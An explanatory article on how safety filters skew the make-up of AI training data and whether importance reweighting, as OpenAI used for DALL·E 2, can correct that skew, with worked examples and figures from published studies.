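# Can reweighting repair the skew that safety filters leave in training data?

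## What does a safety filter do to the remaining data, and what is reweighting?

Companies train chatbots and image generators on enormous collections of text and pictures, mostly from the public internet. Some of this material is violent, sexual, hateful or dangerous, and developers often use a safety filter to remove it before training. A safety filter is a rule, or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), that removes items judged harmful. Filters also remove harmless items, and they remove more from some groups, dialects and subjects than from others, so these make up a smaller share of the training data than of the original collection.

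Reweighting is one possible way to repair the skew. The developer leaves the deleted items out and gives the remaining examples of under-represented kinds extra weight in training, so that each counts as much as two or three ordinary examples. OpenAI did this in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. The idea goes back to sampling methods that statisticians published in the early 1950s.

### Scores and thresholds

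The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and also found website blacklists, toxic-language classifiers, and classifiers that compare a page with reference text of supposedly high quality. A classifier-based filter scores each item by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents this way for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models from scratch on the remaining data and adjusted the threshold to trade safety against usefulness.

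The threshold matters because no classifier perfectly separates harmful documents from harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the drop can be sharp when harmful documents are rare. In an invented example, 10,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 98% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the rest. It removes 9,800 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so about five out of six removals are mistakes.

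Developers often over-filter on purpose. OpenAI set its thresholds to favour recall, reasoning that a model can learn more later but is hard to make forget. Its filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, also chose to over-filter when they removed text related to biological weapons. They began with a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained two or more. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was target material, depending on the test set. Used alone on web text, it removed 8.42% of the documents.

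For the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried running a classifier on the documents flagged by the word list and removing only those that scored above 0.0105, an estimated probability of harm of about 1%. Even with such a low threshold, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so a lot of them were evidently ordinary biology. The share of documents removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%.

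### Why some groups lose more than others

An item's retention probability is the chance that an item of its kind passes the filter. If every kind of item had the same retention probability, filtering would shrink the dataset without changing its proportions.

In practice the probabilities differ, partly because classifiers respond to wording. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews studies of automated moderation, including one in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". It also cites a test that shows how this can happen. Four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs correctly. The paper attributes this gap to the models' training data, where friendly swearing is common but slurs used in solidarity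 are not.

Filters for training data show a pattern similar to that of systems that moderate posts. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automated filters on web text and found 13 of them more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Some of the 16 select for language or quality rather than safety.

Even a filter that made no mistakes could skew the data if harmful content is unevenly spread. OpenAI suspected that its own images might have this problem. Women and men might appear equally often overall, but women might appear more often in sexualized images, so a correct filter would remove more images of women.

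The skew depends on the ratio between groups' retention probabilities, not the ratio between their removal rates, so a group that loses items twice as often as another may end up only slightly rarer. If a filter removes 10% of one dialect and 5% of another, the retention probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, and the first dialect becomes about 5% rarer relative to the second. If it removes 80% and 40%, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.60, and the first dialect becomes two thirds rarer.

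### Ordinary training and weighted training

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its loss is small. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a generator, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the example, so less probable examples have a higher loss.

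Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss. The developer wants a small loss on new cases, but nobody can compute that directly, so the developer uses the loss on the training data instead. This substitution assumes that the training examples and the future cases come from the same distribution, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A filter breaks that assumption whenever the developer wants the model to work on cases like those in the unfiltered data.

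Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by a number $w_i$ before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Any positive numbers will do as weights, but statistics singles out one choice. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the training data at $x$, which for separate categories is just the share of the data that each makes up, and let $q(x)$ be the density in the target distribution, the one the model ought to suit. The importance weight is the target density divided by the training density:

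$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

An example that appears in the training data half as often as it should gets a weight of 2. A common special case, which appears in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), gives each class a weight inversely proportional to its frequency. Up to a constant, these are the importance weights for a target distribution in which all classes are equally common.

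### Cats and dogs

OpenAI illustrates reweighting with photographs of cats and dogs. If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter keeps 50% of the cats and 25% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photographs are of cats. Restoring the original balance means giving each cat photograph a weight of 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75 and each dog photograph a weight of 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5.

| | Cats | Dogs |
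|---|---|---|
| Photographs before the filter | 500 | 500 |
| Retention probability | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Photographs after the filter | 250 | 125 |
| Share after the filter | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Importance weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Photographs × weight | 187.5 | 187.5 |

Cats and dogs now have equal total weight. OpenAI's version leaves the loss on cats unchanged and doubles the loss on every dog, which has the same effect as showing each dog twice. Both versions lead to the same model because their weights have the same 2-to-1 ratio, and multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not change where its minimum is.

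To see what the weights do to a model, suppose a toy generator consists of a single number $\theta$, the probability that its next picture shows a cat. Its loss is $-\log\theta$ on a cat and $-\log(1-\theta)$ on a dog. On the filtered photographs, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2/3$, so the trained generator produces two cats for every dog. With the weights, the lowest point moves to $\theta = 1/2$.

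The same correction works for any loss and any pair of distributions, provided that the training data contain at least some of everything in the target. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind it. Write $\ell(x)$ for a model's loss at $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\mathbb{E}_q$ for averages over the training and target distributions:

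$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

The training density cancels, leaving the average loss over the target. In the pet example, suppose a model's average loss is 1 on cats and 4 on dogs. Its average loss on the original mixture is 2.5. On the filtered photographs the plain average is 2, which is too low because dogs, on which the model does worse, have become rarer. The weighted average is 2/3 × 0.75 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.5 × 4 = 2.5.

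The weighted average is an unbiased estimate, which means it may be too high or too low in any one sample but averages out to the target value over many samples. The identity guarantees this only for the loss of a fixed model. It does not establish whether training with the weights will produce a different model from training without them.

For a filter, the weight can also be written in a form that is often easier to think about. If $s(x)$ is the retention probability of an item and $\bar{s}$ is the share of the dataset that survives, then the density after filtering is $p(x) = q(x)\,s(x)/\bar{s}$, and the importance weight is $\bar{s}/s(x)$. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this form to work by Zadrozny in 2004 on samples that leave out some cases more than others. In the example, 37.5% of the photographs survive and the dogs'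 retention probability is 0.25, so their weight is again 0.375 ÷ 0.25 = 1.5. With real data, developers don't know either density exactly, so they have to estimate the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, often with a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart.

### What kind of change the filter makes

Researchers who study reweighting classify differences between the training data and the target by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs occur with different frequencies, but the relation between input and output does not change. A filter that examines only the photograph fits this description because it makes some photographs rarer without changing their correct labels. A filter that also reads the label may not fit, and Zadrozny's theorem, which Kimura and Hino reproduce, assumes that whether an example is kept depends only on the input.

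Under subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups change while each group's own distribution stays the same. The pets example relies on this assumption, because a single weight for all dogs is right only if the surviving dogs are a fair sample of dogs. If the filter mostly dropped dogs with bared teeth, a weight of 1.5 on every survivor would restore the number of dogs, but dogs with bared teeth would still be underrepresented.

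### A model with no errors left

Weights change the trained model when the model cannot avoid making errors. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The line cannot pass through all the points, so extra weight on those at one end pulls it towards them and away from the others. Similarly, the one-number generator can give more probability to cats only by giving less to dogs.

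Many modern neural networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have enough capacity to fit their whole training set exactly. Fitting it with a training error of zero or nearly zero is called interpolation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of a set of images with random ones, which left no connection between image and label to learn. Standard networks still fitted every label, with no change to the training settings. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) presents evidence that interpolating networks often do well on new data, although statisticians long took a perfect fit as a sign of a bad model, as the textbooks he quotes show. A developer therefore cannot assume that interpolation is a fault that good practice would remove.

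An overparameterized classifier trained to distinguish the 250 cats from the 125 dogs can label all 375 photographs correctly, with zero loss on each. The weighted loss is then 0.75 × 0 for every cat plus 1.5 × 0 for every dog, and it would still be zero if the weights were 1 and 1, or 1 and 1,000. Many different classifiers reach zero loss on these photographs but may disagree about photographs outside the training set, and the weighted loss gives no basis for choosing among them.

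*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) describes two extremes in earlier research. Weighting the loss is optimal when data is plentiful relative to the size of the model, but it fails to equalize performance across classes once an overparameterized model can separate them completely. Later sections trace the second result to proofs about particular classifiers. Importance weights determine which errors a model should avoid at the expense of others, and a model that makes no errors on its training data seems to have no such trade-off left.

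## How much do safety filters skew the data?

The size of the skew depends heavily on what is measured. In public tests, word lists and toxicity classifiers barely changed the balance between men and women named in web text. But when the builders of one training set applied one of those lists to whole pages, they lost more than a third of the pages that a classifier labels as African American English. Filters for weapons-related text have done little harm to models' scores on general tests, although one of them seems to catch about half of ordinary biology papers.

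Most of these figures come from outside the companies that build the largest models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the technical reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Many other reports described it only in general terms. Researchers therefore run published filters on public data, usually text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

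### Men and women named in web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the Common Crawl snapshot of August 2024. They used software to find the names of people and match them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender, place of birth and occupation. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. Two thirds of these mentions were of Western men, 17% of Western women, 12% of "post-colonial" men and 4% of "post-colonial" women. "Post-colonial" roughly means people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in the West such as African Americans.

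They then ran seven filters on the text around those names. Two were word lists, one from Shutterstock that consists mostly of sexual vocabulary and one from HateBase that consists mostly of slurs. Three were toxicity classifiers (Perspective API, profanity-check and one built with the FastText software), all of which had been used to prepare real training data. The last two were quality filters, which are not meant to detect harm. They keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended.

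The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from those percentages, compares the weights needed by the groups that lost the most and the least.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Largest weight ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.01 |
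| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.01 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 1.07 |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 1.21 |

The Shutterstock list had the largest effect of the five safety filters. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, which lowered Western women's share of all mentions from 17.3% to 17.0%. The filter kept about 97.4% of all mentions, so the importance weight for Western women is 0.974 ÷ 0.958, or about 1.02, and the weight for Western men is just under 1. Weights this close to 1 would hardly change a model even if they had their full effect on training. OpenAI found a wider gap between women and men when it counted words in the captions for DALL·E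 2.

When filtering with Perspective API and profanity-check, Stranisci and Hardmeier removed a sentence only if the classifier gave it a toxicity probability of at least 0.8. A lower threshold might have widened the gap between the groups.

The quality filters removed far more, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. After the OpenWebText filter, mentions of Western men would need about 1.2 times the weight of mentions of Western women to restore the original balance. But neither quality filter works as a safety filter, because both made flagged text more common in what remained. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all mentions and 69% of those in sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all mentions and more than 90% of the flagged ones. A study that grouped quality and safety filters together could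 easily and wrongly conclude that filtering for harm removes huge amounts of text and favours women.

### What a group average hides

A group's average loss can be small even when some of its members have large losses. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the safety filters removed. For men, the most common occupations were much the same as in the unfiltered text. For Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five.

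Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 mentions of Western women include 30 of pornographic actors, and that the word list removes 27 of those and 15 of the other 970. That is 42 mentions, or 4.2%, the same share that the real list removed. To restore the original balance within the group, the three surviving mentions of actors would need about ten times the weight of the others. A single weight of 1.02 for all mentions of Western women would leave the actors' share of those mentions as low as the filter made it. A developer may be content with that, and Stranisci and Hardmeier say that removing this kind of text is not necessarily bad.

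Two filters can also remove a group's mentions at the same rate but flag different sentences. The FastText classifier and profanity-check each removed about 0.9% of the mentions of Western women, yet profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Group weights calculated from these removal rates would be nearly the same for both filters despite this difference.

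The method also counts only people with an entry in Wikidata, which leaves out most people and over-represents men and Westerners. It misses phrases such as "a Nigerian nurse" or "the women in the village". These figures therefore would not show whether filters treat ordinary people differently from politicians and film stars.

### African American English and the C4 word list

C4 is a large collection of web text that Google released in 2020 and used to train its language model T5. Its builders dropped every page that matched the Shutterstock list. Dodge and colleagues documented the collection in 2021 and found that the list disproportionately removed African American English. The same work found that such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, according to the summary in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and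 colleagues, 2026).

C4 exists both with and without the word list applied, and Deas and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on both versions. It labelled 447,032 of 395 million pages as African American English in the version without the list, and 280,604 of 365 million in the version with it. Filtering with the list therefore kept about 63% of the pages labelled African American English and 92% of all pages, which gives the labelled pages an importance weight of 0.92 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.5.

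That is much further from 1 than any weight that the same list implied for people named in web text. Part of the reason is probably that Stranisci and Hardmeier counted flagged sentences, whereas C4's filter removes the whole page, and a long page has many more chances to contain a listed word. A list of sexual and vulgar terms will also match casual writing and song lyrics more often than news about politicians.

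The weight of 1.5 is less reliable than it looks from the counts, because the classifier often mislabels pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 of the texts it had picked out. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. A developer who applied the weight to everything with this label would also amplify many texts without features of the dialect.

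The word list also changed the mix of features within the dialect. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterward. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect speakers differently depending on their region and class. Applying a single weight to all text in the dialect cannot restore the original mix of features.

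Newer filters seem to have a similar bias, but nobody can yet turn it into weights. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters disfavoured African American English. They compared average scores, rescaled so that filters with different outputs could be shown on one chart. These scores show which dialect a filter favours, but not how many texts it would remove, which depends on the threshold a developer picks. The researchers also tested the filters on African American English from three sources. Eleven of the 16 rated transcripts of conversation more favourably than both tweets and hip-hop lyrics, and 12 rated tweets more favourably than lyrics. Everyday conversation and rap lyrics would thus have different chances of passing the same filter.

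Importance weights that perfectly corrected for C4's word list would bring African American English back to only about 0.11% of pages, the share the classifier found without the list. In RedPajama-v2, a web collection with relatively little filtering, the share was 0.18%. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since natural conversation is scarce online. To match the dialect's share of American speakers, a developer would have to choose that share as the target, which would require weights far larger than 1.5.

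### Mentions of gender and origin

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues seems at first to show a much larger skew between men and women. They again used about 103,000 pages from Common Crawl, but this time searched for words for genders and nationalities as well as names. They tested four filters, including the Shutterstock and HateBase lists, and three guardrails, models that screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers once the chatbot is in use.

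The Shutterstock list flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged 57% of the sentences about women and 42% of those about men.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not show that any word list removes half of all sentences about men. The figure of 61% means that the Shutterstock list flagged 61% of the sentences about women that at least one filter had flagged. To calculate removal rates, we would also need to know what share of all sentences about each group at least one filter flags. If that share were 2% for both women and men, the list would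 remove 1.2% of the sentences about women and 0.9% of those about men, and the relative weight would be 1.003. If it were 20% for both, the list would remove 12% and 9%, and the weight would be about 1.03. The audit therefore gives no importance weights, and it does not contradict the small gaps in the earlier study.

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalized groups, but among the filters the pattern comes mainly from the Shutterstock list. HateBase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%), as did the toxicity classifier from Dolma, a public training collection (20.5% against 23%). In the most extreme result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8%. With a rate of 99%, the sample may be full of one kind of page,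 such as sexual advertising, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of keeping it and the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by Dolma's classifier, explained how to scrape a wart to examine it. The result fits the low precision that other filters have shown, but it doesn't estimate how often filters err on the web, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and the panel was only two readers from one university.

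### Weapons filters and neighbouring science

A filter for weapons-related knowledge risks underrepresenting subjects more than groups of people. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it trained a later model with downloadable weights, according to a company document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers who mention such filtering have not said precisely what they removed or how much. The researchers therefore trained their own models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

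The researchers' stricter filter used only the word list, and the milder one added the classifier in the last phase of training. They measured the target knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%, and general ability with four tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge (%) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
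| MMLU (%) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests (%) | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. The milder one barely lowered it, and its higher average comes almost entirely from a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Each setting had only one model, so differences of a point or two could be chance. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they were surprised by how little removing roughly a tenth of the data hurt performance, and that they now see under-filtering as the more common concern.

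However, filtering can change the proportions of the data even when test scores are good. The word list's published test results allow a rough estimate of its effect on ordinary biology. One test set contained 9,782 documents on the target topics and 12,884 harmless ones, most of them general biology papers or rewrites of them. The list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on this set, so it must have flagged about 6,900 of the harmless documents, or 53%. If biology papers in the training data fared the same way, their retention probability was about 0.47, compared with 0.92 for all documents, and their importance weight would be about 2. Popular writing about biology uses fewer technical terms and presumably survived more often.

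If this estimate is roughly right, both filtered models were trained on about half of the biology papers they would otherwise have received in the main phase of training, yet their exam scores hardly changed. This is some evidence that a model can tolerate a fairly large skew in its data, at least when the subject remains common enough to learn. But the tests would miss many kinds of loss. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions to measure harmless neighbouring knowledge. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the target, so the tests did not cover the subjects closest to the filtered material.

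In the last phase with the milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The MMLU score for the milder filter therefore reflects both the filtering and the replacement.

The milder filter also removed documents that had nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few randomly chosen documents it had removed. These included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. They name discussion of COVID-19 as a common source of mistakes. The filter may therefore have reduced coverage of the pandemic's economic and social history, which no standard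 exam would detect.

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a classifier for all four kinds of weapons. At the threshold they selected, the model's score on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They found no significant drop in performance on chemistry and biology questions, general knowledge, code or prose. Stricter thresholds did reduce performance, mainly in chemistry and biology. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples, which separates the effect of changing the content from the effect of having less data. They did not publish the share of documents removed, so outsiders cannot calculate any weights.

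The experiment by Chen and colleagues also gives a reason to distrust estimates made from labelled test documents, including the estimate for biology papers above. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when they added the large model as a second step in filtering real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

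Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities for every user. More precise filtering may do less damage to neighbouring subjects, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explores filtering tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, instead of whole documents. Neither Anthropic nor O'Brien and colleagues measured in their experiments how the filters affected dialects or groups of people.

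## How did OpenAI reweight the filtered data for DALL·E 2?

OpenAI trained a classifier to tell images in the filtered dataset from images in the original one, then used its output to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. OpenAI reported that this nearly removed the skew in the captions it checked and made a test model behave more like one trained on unfiltered data. However, it published no counts of generated images. The academic work that introduced the method OpenAI adapted has better measurements of how such weights affect an image generator.

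### Building the filters

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained its own classifiers to filter out images with graphic violence or sexual content. Its staff started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then looked for images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong.

To find harmless images that a classifier wrongly flagged, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold so low that it caught nearly all harmful images, then had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data. They noted which harmful images these versions tended to miss and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones.

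The finished filters, which removed about 5% of the images, examined only the pictures and ignored the captions.

### A small skew in captions, a large one in pictures

OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier image generator. It trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less violence and sexual content when prompted for them, but it sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced men almost exclusively.

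OpenAI used the captions to measure the skew across the whole dataset. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. This skew is modest, since restoring the original balance between the two words would require giving images with "woman" in the caption about 1.09 times (0.94 ÷ 0.86) the weight of images with "man".

The skew in the captions overall seems too small to explain the result for "a ceo". Suppose the unfiltered model produced 80 men and 20 women per hundred images. If filtering had skewed pictures of CEOs only as much as the captions, a model that matched its filtered data would produce about 81 men. For such a model to produce 98 men, the filters would have to keep pictures of female CEOs only about one twelfth as often as pictures of male CEOs.

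The filters may have removed a far larger share of pictures of businesswomen than of women in general, which the overall word count would not show. The model may also have exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Weights that vary with the content of the picture could correct the first problem, but even perfect weights might leave some of the second. OpenAI did not publish how many images it generated for the prompt or how many captions mentioned both women and CEOs, so its account doesn't settle which explanation is right.

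### From a probability to a weight

OpenAI wanted to make the filtered data resemble the unfiltered data, including whatever biases the unfiltered data already had. Choosing one weight for women and another for men would have corrected only the groups that someone had thought to check, so OpenAI wanted a largely automatic method that would also find other kinds of image the filters had made rarer.

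The method needs a second classifier, separate from the safety filters. OpenAI drew images at random from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained this classifier to predict which dataset each image came from, treating the two as equally likely beforehand. As before, let $q(x)$ be the density of an image in the target data, here the unfiltered set, and $p(x)$ its density in the filtered set. A perfect classifier would give image $x$ a probability of $q(x)/(q(x)+p(x))$ of coming from the unfiltered set. Dividing this by the probability of the filtered set gives the importance weight:

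$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = w(x)$$

In OpenAI's example, the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set, so its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. About 95% of images survived the filters, so a weight of 4 implies that such an image had about a 0.95 ÷ 4, or 0.24, chance of surviving. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, because such images are equally common in both sets.

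For the classifier, OpenAI used a linear probe on a small version of CLIP, a model it had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. OpenAI chose a weak one so that the classifier would respond to broad categories of image instead of relearning the filters' exact rule.

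Most of the weights were probably much closer to 1 than to 4. If OpenAI's word frequencies are shares of all captions, images with "woman" in the caption needed an average weight of 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.16, which corresponds to a classifier probability of 54%. If that probability were just two percentage points too low, at 52%, the weight would be 1.08, and about half of the correction would be lost.

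### The method OpenAI adapted

*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) had already used a classifier this way to train image generators. The method is for a developer who has a large, skewed collection of images and a smaller reference collection with the right proportions. Neither collection needs labels for gender or any other attribute.

Their algorithm first trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Each image in the skewed collection gets a weight equal to the odds that it came from the reference collection, while the reference images keep a weight of 1. The generator trains on both collections, with each image's loss multiplied by its weight.

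Choi and colleagues tested the algorithm on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They used the labels only to create skewed collections and to check the results. In one experiment, the skewed collection was 90% women and the reference collection was half women and half men. In another, the skewed collection was 80% women. A third experiment had four groups, defined by gender and whether the person had black hair. Women with black hair made up 6.3% of the skewed collection, while each group made up a quarter of the reference collection.

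The generator was BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. After training BigGAN, the researchers used a classifier to estimate each group's share of the generated faces. They then calculated the discrepancy, the distance between these shares and those in the reference collection.

The researchers compared the weighted generator with two others trained on the same images. One gave every image equal weight. The other, a conditional generator, was trained with labels showing which collection each image came from, and the researchers then had it generate images of the reference kind. The table shows how much lower the discrepancy was with weights, averaged over reference collections ranging from a tenth of the skewed collection's size to its full size. The second column, calculated from the group proportions,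 shows how large a correction each experiment required.

| Skewed collection | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Reduction compared with equal weights (%) | Reduction compared with conditional generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 9.0 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| 80% women | 4.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Four groups | 6.9 | 32.5 | 4.4 |

In these experiments, the weights clearly changed what the generator produced. The generator with equal weights was trained on the same images, so the improvement did not come from adding the reference collection. On average, at least half of the discrepancy remained, but some individual results were much better. In one batch of 100 faces from the first experiment, the classifier labelled 52 as women and 48 as men. In a simpler test with computer-made scenes, where most floors were red and the rest blue, weighting reduced the discrepancy in floor colour from 0.468 to 0.002.

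Training on the reference collection alone would have avoided the skew, but it produced no recognizable faces. The weights also slightly reduced image quality. Choi and colleagues warn that the generator learns an under-represented group from few examples, so the faces it adds to balance the groups may vary less in other ways. For example, a generator could produce equal numbers of men and women but make the men look too much alike.

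The researchers recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the images it gives a probability of 0.8 should come from the reference collection. Most of their classifiers passed this check without adjustment. They also tried raising the weights to a power, which turns a weight of 4 into 2 if the power is 0.5. This makes the weights less extreme, but corrects less of the skew if the original weights were accurate.

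OpenAI's problem was easier in one way, because the overall imbalance between "woman" and "man" required a much smaller correction than any in the table. But Choi and colleagues could train their generator on the reference collection, and OpenAI could not, because its reference was the unfiltered data, which contained the images it wanted to keep out. Their method also assumes that every kind of image in the reference collection can occur in the skewed one, which is not true when a filter is designed to remove certain kinds of image. Finally, GLIDE and DALL·E 2 are diffusion models, which are trained differently from BigGAN.

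### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI tested the weights' effect on a model's output by using them to fine-tune (train further) the filtered GLIDE model. On the biased examples OpenAI had already found, the fine-tuned model's behaviour "much more closely matched" that of the unfiltered model. This is OpenAI's only published evidence of how the weights affect generated images, and it includes no numbers.

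The result is encouraging but may overstate the effect. Examples that look badly biased in one test may do so partly by chance, and these tend to look less extreme in a second test even without a repair. OpenAI also did not report fine-tuning a copy of the model for the same length of time without weights, which would have separated the effect of the weights from the effect of extra training. Because the model had already learned from the filtered data, the test does not show how a model trained with the weights from the start would behave.

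In its other test, OpenAI weighted each caption word in the filtered dataset by the weight of its image, then compared the word frequencies with those in the unfiltered data. The reductions for "man" and "woman" became 1% and −1%, meaning that one word was slightly more common than before filtering. It isn't certain which, because OpenAI's sentence gives the two earlier figures in the wrong order. The gap between the two reductions shrank from 8 percentage points to 2, and the weights also brought most of the other words that OpenAI checked closer to their original frequencies.

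This is good evidence that the weights reflect a real effect of the filters, because the classifier estimated them from images and OpenAI checked them against text. But the calculation uses only the dataset, so it doesn't show whether the weights affected the model.

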